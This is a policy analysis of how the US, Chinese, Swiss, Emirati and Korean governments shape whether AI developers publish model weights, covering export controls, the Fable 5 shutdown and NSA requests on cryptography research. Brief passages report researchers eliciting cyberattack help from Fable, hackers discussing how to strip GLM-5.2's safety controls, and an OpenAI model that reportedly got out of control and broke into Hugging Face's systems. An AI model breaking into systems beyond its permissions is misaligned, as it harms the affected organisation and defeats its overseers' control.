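Chinese planners have supported open-source AI since 2017, and reaffirmed that support in the 2021 five-year plan and the August 2025 "AI+" initiative. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes the public funding for these policies. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half. The central government subsidizes the use of hosted models and the purchase of licenses for trained ones. Governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested millions in developing open-source AI, and public money supports large open datasets.

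Most of this spending doesn't depend on whether a developer publishes its weights. Cheap electricity lowers the cost of running a closed model just as much as an open one. It may not have helped either kind much, since data centres in those three regions were using only 20% to 30% of their capacity.

Subsidies for hosted access could even favor closed models. If a customer spends a subsidy on a closed model, the developer and its partners get all of it. If the customer chooses an open model, the money may go to a competing host that paid nothing to train it. Xu and colleagues similarly found that, in their theoretical market, a subsidy for use could lead a developer to become less open. The local investments in open-source AI are a clearer incentive to publish, but they amount to millions, which is little compared with the cost of a frontier model.

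Luong notes that Chinese open models multiplied during these years of state support. In a database kept by the research group Epoch AI, their number rose more than tenfold, from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, while the number of American open models rose nearly threefold, from 213 to 622. Much of the difference in growth rates comes from China's low starting point, since American developers added 409 models in that time and Chinese developers added 305. The totals also count small, specialized models the same as flagships.

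A better sign of a national difference is that Chinese developers have had more open models than closed ones since 2023, while American developers have always had more closed ones. State policy may have contributed, as may shortages of chips and paying customers, but state shareholding came too late to explain DeepSeek's R1 or V4. Luong doesn't settle whether China prefers openness or adopted it out of necessity.

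### Did officials order Alibaba to publish Qwen?

In July 2026, some people speculated that the government had ordered Alibaba to publish the weights of its new flagship model, Qwen3.8-Max. This was understandable, because Alibaba had been keeping its Max models closed and then promised to publish Qwen3.8-Max in the week of Xi's speech. Alibaba also has so many businesses in China that it depends on official goodwill and would find it hard to refuse a request from senior leaders.

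But Moonshot launched Kimi K3 that same week, which gave Alibaba a commercial reason to publish. The government's known contacts with Alibaba that month also suggest that it didn't order the release. Reuters reported in July that authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about possibly restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones, as it notes in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026). It would be strange for officials to discuss keeping Alibaba's best models from foreigners and, in the same month, order the company to release one to everybody.

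Beijing could have encouraged a release while discussing restrictions, strange as that would be, because different parts of a government can want different things. The commerce ministry was leading the talks about restrictions, while someone else in the government may have wanted an impressive release to go with the president's speech.

Speaking to conference visitors, Chinese lab leaders reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. This doesn't show whether anyone pressed Alibaba to publish a model, and lab leaders have good reasons not to tell foreign visitors about either kind of official pressure.

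The alleged order therefore remains speculation based on circumstantial evidence. A copy of the order would change that, as would an account from an official or Alibaba manager who had seen it.

### The draft export catalogue

The evidence for a permission system is much better, because the government published its proposal. China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export ("prohibited") or may export only with a license ("restricted"). Government ministries have revised it several times since 2001. In July 2025, they added several technologies for making lithium-ion batteries, which CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025) treats as a sign that China was confident of leading the world in them. A year later, soon after the launch of Kimi K3, *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs* (Yang, 2026) reported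 that AI controls might appear in the next revision.

On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 14 as prohibited and 26 as restricted (商务部 2026). Twenty-three of the 40 are in AI and cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The other 17 concern biomedicine and solar power.

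China's export bans cover software that uses AI to write and mutate malicious code. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reports that companies also could not export the core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data, or agents designed for settings such as national defense. These bans wouldn't affect a typical commercial chatbot.

The restricted list matters more for companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba. It includes AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities, some chip designs, and models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max exceed the size limit, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, does not. Size is only a rough guide to ability, and a developer could avoid the limit by training a slightly smaller model. The capability test would catch some of those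 models, but it could also restrict a model that officials had no reason to worry about until it overtook its rivals.

A restriction would affect models very differently depending on how they reached people abroad. A commerce ministry spokesperson told reporters that the main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country.

| How a restricted model reaches users abroad | Treatment under the draft |
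|---|---|
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| New publication of the weights | Automatic license |
| Installation on the company's own cloud abroad | Can qualify for an automatic license |
| Other installation on servers abroad | License required |
| API, website, app or online software | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on the user's device | Outside the controls |

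An automatic license would let a company export almost as soon as it filed the paperwork. Under the draft, Alibaba could publish a restricted model worldwide with an automatic license, but it might need an ordinary one to install the same model privately in one foreign company's data centre.

That result makes more sense if officials want to support open source and learn what is about to leave the country than if they mainly want to keep strong models away from foreigners. The spokesperson said the easier treatment was meant to support open source. But filing would also let officials object quietly before a company published anything, and the ministries could later make the automatic licenses harder to get. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes that Beijing is using the proposal to make clear that it can shut off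 the outflow, without doing so now.

Much would depend on the definition of open source, which the spokesperson did not give. DeepSeek's MIT license should qualify under almost any definition. Moonshot's license for Kimi K3 requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement, and many programmers would say a model with that requirement isn't open source. If officials agreed, a company publishing on those terms might need an ordinary license.

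The government could also use the controls to reward friendly countries. The spokesperson promised extra help with exports needed for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China proposed. Countries outside the organization might still download public weights, but they could find it harder to get a strong Chinese model installed on their own servers before its weights are published.

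The draft partly settles the disagreement over Xi's speech. Webster's reading fits better, because a government that had decided to accept the risks of open weights wouldn't need a licensing system for them. But the draft's automatic licenses do support the view that Xi meant what he said about open source.

Public comments closed on 15 November. As of early December, the ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue, so the new bans and licenses are still proposals.

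### The registration rule already in force

Chinese companies have one new duty, which is to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the listed technologies. The duty began on 16 October and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. The ministry applies it to companies that transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license it for use there, or let its owner come under foreign control. Companies must also register exports they had already begun but not finished.

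Exporters judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. They then tell the ministry who is sending and receiving it, where it is going, what it is for and how much money they expect to earn. The announcement describes no test that companies must pass and no grounds for refusing a registration. Legally, then, registering is closer to giving notice than to asking permission, though a company would probably take an objection from the ministry seriously.

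On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration. The registrations covered both publishing models and licensing them for use overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The headline of Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) overstates this by implying that the companies had passed a review. The proposed export controls weren't in force, so the companies didn't have to clear them. People abroad were already using the companies' models, and the proposed controls didn't cover hosted access.

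DeepSeek's registration is a little puzzling, since even its V4-Pro is below the size limit. Perhaps its models meet the capability test, or it plans to release something larger. It may also have registered as a precaution, because companies decide for themselves whether the rule covers them and have little to gain by deciding it doesn't. The form has fields for a recipient and a destination, which doesn't suit an open release very well because published weights can go to anyone.

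Both companies finished registering within six days of the rule taking effect, which is encouraging for other developers. The CCTV-linked account told readers that AI companies could continue selling their products as usual, which shows what state media wanted people to believe about the rule. All this is weaker evidence of how the ministry will treat a company with a stronger model, because two successful registrations don't rule out delays for others.

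### What the draft would mean for three large models

Moonshot and Alibaba published the weights of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max before the draft export controls existed. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that the controls would exclude technology already in the public domain, so they should not cover either set of weights, despite the models' size.

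Moonshot's agreements with foreign hosts are a less certain case. A host that only pays for the right to sell access to K3 receives no technology it couldn't already download. If Moonshot also supplied unpublished software for running the model efficiently, or gave the host an early copy of the next model, that could count as a new export. Moonshot would then have to check whether it needed to register now and whether it would need a license later.

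Qwen4-Max would be treated differently because Alibaba hasn't published its weights. Alibaba could still sell hosted access outside the controls, however large or capable the model was. If the model met either test for restriction, Alibaba could still publish the weights with an automatic license, provided officials accepted the release as open source. Installing the model in a foreign customer's own data centre would probably require an ordinary license.

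The draft therefore didn't require Alibaba to keep Qwen4-Max closed. It may have given the company a small reason to do so, since hosted access needs no license. Alibaba launched the model on 16 November, the day after public comments closed, before it could know what the final catalogue would contain. A company in that position can start with hosted access and publish the model later.

None of the sources on the draft show that the draft caused Alibaba's return to a closed flagship. The ministries' announcement doesn't name any models, and the October news reports came out before Qwen4-Max did. The connection is a guess based on the dates and on Alibaba's part in the summer talks. Officials may have told the company something in those talks that they left out of the draft, but this is also a guess.

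The guess is less likely because Alibaba was already keeping flagships closed a year before the draft, and it had commercial reasons to do so. Other Chinese developers also kept strong models public while the rules were pending. People could still download Zhipu's GLM-5.3 (EconoTimes, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026), even though Zhipu had taken part in the same talks as Alibaba. DeepSeek also kept publishing. If officials were quietly telling companies to stop, either they didn't tell all of them or some didn't comply.

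## How does Washington influence what American companies release?

Washington, like Beijing, officially encourages open models. In July 2025, the Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan, which supports open-source and open-weight AI for mostly practical reasons (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). Startups can build on an open model without depending on its developer, organizations with sensitive data can run it themselves, and academics need the weights for rigorous experiments. The administration also hoped that American open models would become the standard in business and research around the world.

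The plan left the decision to publish "fundamentally up to the developer". It asked federal agencies only to create a supportive environment.

### What agencies have done for open models

Cloud companies often want long contracts that startups and universities can't afford. To make computing power easier to rent, the plan proposed a market where buyers could get capacity at short notice or fix a price in advance, as they can with commodities. It also called for agencies to write a new research strategy, help smaller businesses adopt open models, and expand the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time, models and data.

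By late August 2026, the research resource had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, according to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). The government had not created the market in computing power, though Nvidia and six financial institutions had signed preliminary agreements for private financing platforms. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, had evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2. CAISI and its British counterpart had also made a first assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities. The Wilson Center found no public record of how agencies use these results.

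Like most of China's AI subsidies, cheaper computing helps closed models as much as open ones, and nothing in the plan makes up for the sales that OpenAI or Anthropic would lose by publishing a flagship. OpenAI published gpt-oss 13 days after the plan came out, but it had announced its intention to do so that spring. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) recommends that the government give companies incentives to use permissive licenses, which would reward open releases more directly.

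### The Biden-era rule on closed weights

The Biden administration had been more cautious. Interconnects notes that its 2023 executive order on AI barely addressed open models, except to include them among the models that needed testing before release if their training took more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. A later Commerce Department report was much more favorable to open models.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the "AI diffusion" rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than about $10^{26}$ operations. A company could still serve foreign customers from computers in the United States, because the weights never left the country. The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open one. Officials judged that the benefits of open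 models outweighed the risks at a time when the strongest models were closed.

The rule would therefore have required a license to send closed weights to a foreign data centre, but no license to publish them. China's draft export catalogue is similarly lenient toward publication.

Companies never had to comply with the rule, because the Commerce Department announced in May 2025, shortly before the main requirements were due to take effect, that it would rescind it. The department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The administration largely kept to this hands-off policy on models for about a year.

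### How the government took Claude Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 worldwide on 9 June 2026. It had the same underlying abilities as the restricted Mythos model but more safeguards. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, researchers at Amazon then used Fable to get information on how to carry out a cyberattack.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut both models down for everybody to be sure of complying. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. As far as Anthropic could tell, the concern was that someone had asked Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, which other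 public models could also do.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. The government did not publish the letter or explain its legal basis. Just Security thinks the most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a license for an activity that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chip technology to China, but never to bar all foreigners from a product that had been free of controls.

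The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic had added safeguards that sent some cybersecurity questions to a weaker model. According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the company also promised to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release. So the government obtained changes to a model already on the market and early access to future ones without owning a share in Anthropic.

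The order could work only because Anthropic had not published Fable's weights.

### OpenAI's staggered release of GPT-5.6

On 25 June, with Fable still offline, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

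OpenAI agreed, though it said this was not its preferred way to release models. Its own safety policy didn't call for the restriction. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the largest GPT-5.6 model had not reached the policy's "critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI linked the request to an executive order of 2 June that told agencies to build a framework for vetting models, but the framework didn't exist yet.

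The administration dropped the limits in early July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that a White House official denied the administration had cleared the model, saying OpenAI didn't need permission. That may be legally correct, but OpenAI had just watched the government switch off a competitor's best product, so refusing the limits would have been a large risk.

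### The July dispute over open weights

Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 on 16 July drew attention to models that Washington couldn't switch off. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, although the government had not yet written detailed standards for either. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer's office called Chinese distillation of American models a form of intellectual property theft. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

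The headline fits Anthropic better than OpenAI. OpenAI wanted a national framework for testing models, but its spokesperson said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness".

A group of technology companies responded with an open letter on 24 July. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists the first 25 signatories, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) counts more than 270 by 3 August. The signatories asked policymakers to give startups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also wanted the law to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) reads the letter as an attempt to prevent a ban, and thinks the fear of one was reasonable after what had happened to Fable.

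The letter never mentions Chinese models. A few days earlier, the Little Tech Association, a group of nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies, had explicitly asked the White House and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick not to restrict access to Chinese open-weight models, according to Science and Technology Daily's *No Barriers Can Stop Open-source AI Tide*. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state and openly sides with the association, but the association has an obvious financial motive. The article cites an estimate that Chinese models cost 60% to 80% less than leading American ones.

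The companies in this dispute nearly all stood to gain from the policy they supported:

| Organization | Coalition letter | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Original signatory | Sells chips to whoever runs the models |
| Microsoft | Original signatory | Rents out computing; also owns part of OpenAI |
| Meta | Original signatory | Sells advertising; publishes some models |
| Hugging Face | Original signatory | Runs the main website for sharing open models |
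| Mistral, Reflection | Original signatories | Build their business on open-weight models |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Original signatory | Invests in startups that need cheap models |
| Mozilla | Original signatory | Makes software and has no frontier model to sell |
| Amazon | Signed later | Rents out computing; also invests in Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Google | Signed later | Rents out computing, sells Gemini and invests in Anthropic |
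| OpenAI | Signed later | Sells closed models; has published weaker ones |
| Anthropic | Not on the August list | Sells closed models and publishes none |

Most of the early signatories sell products or services that complement open models, and Taboga expects open weights to shift profits toward such companies. The later signatures from OpenAI and Google are weaker evidence of their interests, because the letter didn't commit anyone to publishing a model. Microsoft, Amazon and Google can also profit from closed models through their investments, so defending open models protects these companies whichever kind customers choose.

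### Security and competition

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stresses that developers lose control of a model once its weights are public, and the coalition concedes this in its letter. Although the R Street Institute's *Model Panic* opposes restrictions, it includes evidence that supports this concern. Within weeks of GLM-5.2's release, researchers found it about as good as leading American models at finding software flaws, and hackers on Russian-language sites were discussing how to remove its safety controls.

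Mozilla's technology chief replies in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026) that a company can cut off only its own customers. Attackers can still download one of the many models already public, several of them from Chinese companies that American law can't easily reach. This is a good argument against restricting an American model that is no better than those, but it doesn't apply to one that is well ahead, since publishing it would give attackers capabilities they don't already have. By autumn 2026, the best American open-weight models still trailed the Chinese ones, so a ban on publishing models at that level would have withheld little from attackers.

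The coalition supporting open weights also argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outside researchers can find flaws in open models that a closed developer would miss. Science and Technology Daily reports that when an OpenAI model got out of control and broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help fight it off.

Frank argues in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* that people seeking to make biological or chemical weapons lack laboratory skill, equipment and materials, rather than text from a model. The government could control those directly, but the Wilson Center's audit found that it had not introduced the stronger enforcement the Action Plan called for in screening orders of synthetic DNA. Until it does, someone who has used a model's help with the first steps will face fewer barriers.

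The economic argument against restrictions is that customers will go elsewhere. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the Fable order, and its founder publicly lamented the sudden restriction of frontier models. The R Street Institute says the shutdown gave Chinese developers a boost and showed foreign customers that Washington had a "kill switch". The effect on foreign customers seems likely, but the institute offers no usage figures to support the claimed boost. It also describes GLM-5.2 as within one percentage point of leading American models, whereas Taboga puts it about five points below the best closed model on a broad index, and some customers would have preferred to wait 18 days for Fable.

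Critics of Anthropic, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, say rules against open weights would protect the largest companies from cheaper competitors. Amodei made the same safety argument to Congress in 2023, when open models threatened Anthropic's sales much less. That suggests he believes it, though Anthropic would still profit if lawmakers agreed with him.

### What the law allows

As of early December 2026, Washington does not appear to have adopted a general ban on publishing model weights or on private companies using Chinese ones. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in June 2025, would bar federal agencies from using AI made by companies in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, with exceptions for purposes such as research. It would not restrict private users.

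Senator Tom Cotton wanted to go much further, and on 30 July he asked Lutnick to forbid any company that does business with the government from using Chinese open models. That would include Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which were in talks with Moonshot the next month about selling access to Kimi K3. Such a rule could therefore take Chinese models off the largest American clouds without banning anyone from downloading them.

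Commerce could also try sending a letter like Anthropic's to an American developer that was about to publish its weights. The letter would have to arrive before the release, because export rules generally don't cover material that is already public. The developer might challenge it as a restriction on speech, and the outcome would be hard to predict.

### The NSA and cryptography

In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and to keep any further work within a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. The Times cited people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

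The companies said in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects internet traffic while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had promptly told the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

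They had also restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. Both were adding safeguards so that their commercial and internal models wouldn't help develop new attacks. But they didn't announce a pause or mention a request for one. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

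The next day, a second account, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), reported that the administration had asked the companies to pause and that it was unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. On 8 December, the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The reports may still be right, because an agency could truthfully say that after asking for a pause in one narrow field.

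None of these accounts names a law that would have let the NSA order a pause. Export controls could stop a company from sharing its findings with foreign employees, but they don't obviously let officials forbid American employees to keep doing mathematics. The agency has relied on persuasion before, as in the early 1980s, when it got many academic cryptographers to voluntarily submit their papers for review before publication.

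The companies still had reasons to listen. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Those requests presumably came before the June order, so Anthropic had already learned that the government might follow a request with an order. Anthropic was also planning to go public, and investors dislike the risk that officials could shut off a company's main product. Bove also mentions federal contracts, but these probably matter less to a company that sells mostly to businesses.

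The companies may have wanted much of this secrecy anyway. Both depend on this encryption, and both said they were hurrying to replace it in their own systems by the first half of 2027. Security researchers also normally restrict access to a dangerous finding until others can protect themselves. The pause is therefore the clearest test of the NSA's influence, because the companies had less reason to want it. If they kept working, the agency had enough influence to be consulted but could not stop the research.

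### Is Washington nationalizing AI informally?

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that "soft nationalization is already underway". It describes a gradual process in which companies stay private while officials gain control over their decisions. The government first uses reports and tests to learn what companies are building, then gets a say in who may use the models, and later ties the companies into military and intelligence work. It would seize a company only if these steps failed or a crisis struck.

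Washington has taken the first step, mostly by agreement. The June executive order rejected licensing but set up a voluntary process for officials to test a frontier model for 30 days before release. The government also took the second step, at least temporarily, with Fable and GPT-5.6. There are signs of the third step, since The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA.

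VandeHei adds that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and compares the NSA's scrutiny to a secret regulatory regime. He doesn't name the models. They may be Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, which the public already knew about. If there are others, officials have more control over releases than the public record shows, and outsiders can't judge how well they use it.

"Nationalization" is still a misleading word for this. Drug companies need government permission to sell a new medicine, but they aren't considered nationalized. The American government owns no part of OpenAI or Anthropic, doesn't choose their managers and doesn't take their profits. That could change, since President Trump has shown interest in public stakes in AI companies and the government already has one in the chipmaker Intel.

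The companies have also refused important requests. Anthropic declined to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Defense Department did not control the company, so in February it punished the refusal by labeling Anthropic a "supply-chain risk." Anthropic lost business with the department and its partners, but it kept its policy and continued to grow.

"Informal licensing" describes the situation better. In June, Anthropic and OpenAI did not know the standard, the deadline or how to appeal, as companies would in an ordinary licensing system. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

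### American and Chinese tools

The two governments' tools differ in their legal force, in how much the public can learn about them and in what officials have done with them so far:

| Tool | Legal force | Transparency | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Action Plan | None over developers | Public | Help for researchers; tests of Chinese models |
| US early testing of models | Voluntary | Public order, classified tests | Anthropic promised access after the Fable dispute |
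| US export-control letter | Binding | Unpublished | Took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for 18 days |
| US informal requests | None identified | Known mainly through the press | Staggered release of GPT-5.6; reported request on cryptography |
| Chinese encouragement and subsidies | None over developers | Largely public | Years of support for open source |
| Chinese export registration | Binding | Public rule | DeepSeek and MiniMax registered |
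| Chinese draft export catalogue | None until final | Public draft with a comment period | None |
| Chinese informal guidance | Unclear | Private | Talks about limiting foreign access; no proven order to publish |

On this evidence, the American government has intervened more forcefully than China's. It took a leading model off the market with an unpublished letter, while China published its proposed controls and invited comments. Washington's strongest known action was against hosted access, where a company can carry out an order within hours. China's draft does not restrict hosted access.

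The Chinese government nevertheless has more ways to pressure companies. The Cairo Review lists cybersecurity reviews, data rules, mandatory model registration, government purchasing and control over computing capacity, and concludes that China is closer to steering its developers than the United States is. With that much influence, officials may rarely need to issue a formal order.

The public is also less likely to hear about it when Chinese authorities intervene. Anthropic announced the June order and criticized it on the day it arrived. A Chinese company that received a similar letter would probably comply and blame technical problems.

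## What do publicly funded developers release?

The US and Chinese governments mostly try to influence companies that private investors built. Some other governments fund models from the start, through universities, research institutes or grants to companies. If public money leads developers to publish their weights, the effect should be easiest to see in these models.

Most publicly funded developers publish their models. But most also trail the frontier and sell little access to their models, so they would lose little by publishing, whoever paid for the work. State-backed developers that could lose customers by publishing can help show whether public funding or having little to lose explains the decision to publish, as can companies that changed their terms when they took public money.

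### What a government may want

Officials often call their aim "sovereign AI", meaning a country's ability to develop and run AI without depending on foreign companies or governments. In June 2026, foreign users of Claude Fable 5 learned how quickly they could lose access to an American model. Published weights solve only part of this problem. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) point out in *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* that a developer may stop publishing, which would leave its users with an aging model. In October, a South Korean official observed that even China, which had pursued open weights, was moving toward export controls on its best models (조, 2026, *과기정통부 “AI 인프라·모델·활용 경쟁력 강화로 3강 도약”*).

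To be independent in this sense, a country needs the weights, enough chips to run them and people who can train the next version. None of this requires letting foreigners download the model. A government's other aims favor quite different kinds of release:

| Aim | What the government needs | Release that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Service in its own languages | Suitable training text and local applications | Hosted access can work; published weights let others adapt the model |
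| Independence from foreign suppliers | Weights, chips and expertise at home | Published or private weights |
| Public accountability | Outsiders who can inspect the model and its training | Weights, data and code |
| Prestige | A model that people abroad notice | Depends on whether wide use or exclusivity impresses them |
| Income | Something customers will pay for | Hosted access or a license with fees |
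| Defense | A model the military can run and alter itself | Weights that the government controls |

A defense ministry can do everything it needs with a private copy of the weights, including further training on secret data. Publishing them would let an adversary search the same model for weaknesses. The ministry could instead start from a public model and keep its modified version secret. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* predicts a permanent split between commercial AI and classified AI that governments build on different data.

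South Korea already faces this choice because its government plans a security-focused model for the public sector (Lee, 2026, *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*). In the newspaper column *국가대표 AI, 모두의 AI 그리고 프런티어 AI의 구분*, 이 (2026) asks how much of such a model can rest on a shared general-purpose base, and when it needs separate training and closed weights.

### Switzerland's Apertus

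Two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, develop Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, which also supplies the computing time. They released the first versions in September 2025, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* states that the license is Apache 2.0, which is permissive.

Besides the weights, the developers published the training code, the evaluation tools, scripts for reconstructing the training data, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). Outsiders can therefore examine what went into the model and how it changed during training.

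That makes it harder to hide questionable data, and the team also restricted what it used. Website owners can put instructions in a file called robots.txt asking automated collectors to stay away. The team followed the instructions in place in January 2025, even for copies of pages that others had collected years earlier.

The team also tried to stop Apertus from reciting its training text. A model normally learns to predict every token in that text, so it may memorize a passage that appears many times. The "Goldfish" method leaves some tokens out of the calculation that adjusts the weights. The model never learns to predict those tokens from that passage, so its output tends to depart from the original. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that this prevented word-for-word recall even of texts that appeared 128 times in training.

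The main training data covered 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it was in languages other than English. The team also prepared training examples in Romansh, a Swiss national language with only tens of thousands of speakers. A national university can treat that work as part of its job, while a company would struggle to justify it by expected sales.

The developers' stated reasons fit what they released. One developer says in EPFL's *Apertus* that the project is "not a conventional case of technology transfer from research to product". CSCS (2026) says the long-term goal is a sovereign AI infrastructure that offers an open alternative to commercial models.

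Apertus was far behind the frontier at release. Hernández-Cano and colleagues call it the leading "fully open" model, a category that excludes nearly all the best open-weight models because their developers withhold the training data. The first version handled only text. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) describes reasoning as one of the improvements in Apertus 1.5, which came out in July 2026, 18 months after DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1. The Swiss team has not announced a stronger model that it is withholding, and it had no model business that releasing Apertus could hurt.

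### Falcon and K2 in the United Arab Emirates

The Technology Innovation Institute, the Abu Dhabi government's research institute, used several sets of license terms for its Falcon models in 2023. In May, it released Falcon-40B under a license that charged commercial users a 10% royalty on revenue from the model above $1 million. It dropped the royalty within about a week and switched to the Apache 2.0 license.

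In September, the institute published the larger Falcon-180B but barred anyone from selling hosted access to it without separate permission. Moonshot used a similar restriction for Kimi K3 three years later. Even a government institute with no outside shareholders may want to keep hosting income for itself, or at least decide who earns it.

The institute reported that Falcon-180B performed about as well as Google's PaLM 2 and slightly worse than GPT-4, which was then six months old. The institute had also released 600 billion tokens of its web data, compared with the 3.5 trillion tokens it used to train the model.

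The public body that oversees the institute set up a company, AI71, in November 2023 to sell services based on Falcon, and in February 2024 it pledged $300 million to a foundation for open-source Falcon models. The models fell further behind. The largest in the 2025 Falcon-H1 family had 34 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as DeepSeek's R1. The institute has not announced a stronger Falcon model that it keeps closed.

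Abu Dhabi also funds the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which develops the K2 family of models (unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2). In September 2025, the university and the Emirati technology company G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 license. They said it rivaled much larger models at mathematics.

Researchers at ETH Zurich searched K2 Think's public training data and found some of the problems that the developers had used to test the model. They concluded that it was no better than other models of similar size. With only the weights, they would have had much more trouble finding the overlap. The university lost some prestige by publishing the data, but became more accountable.

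The university had built K2 Think on Alibaba's Qwen, so the model was also not very sovereign. The university then trained K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model, from scratch. It published the weights, data, code and checkpoints in December 2025 and used K2-V2 as the base for a new K2 Think. The university had few model sales to protect, and G42 sells computing services, which free models can make more useful.

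### South Korea's tournament

South Korea's program is more informative because the government pays private companies, some of which already sold AI. In June 2025 the government announced a competition to build domestic foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others can adapt. It chose five teams that August and planned to eliminate the weakest every six months until two remained. Kan and colleagues put the total budget at about $350 million.

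The Ministry of Science and ICT paid for data, chips and recruiting researchers from abroad. Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies* reports that the ministry also gave teams credit for proposing to let other companies use their models commercially. Kan and colleagues say the contest required teams to publish the technical components. By either account, openness helped a company get public money.

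The ministry's support was substantial compared with what the models cost. For the round that began in September 2026, it offered each remaining team about 1,000 advanced chips. Renting them for six months would cost roughly 40 billion won, or about $30 million, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*. Kan and colleagues estimate that the startup Motif Technologies spent about $15 million on computing for its Motif 3 model, including experiments. Being able to offer a team twice that amount for half a year gives the ministry a lot of influence over the terms.

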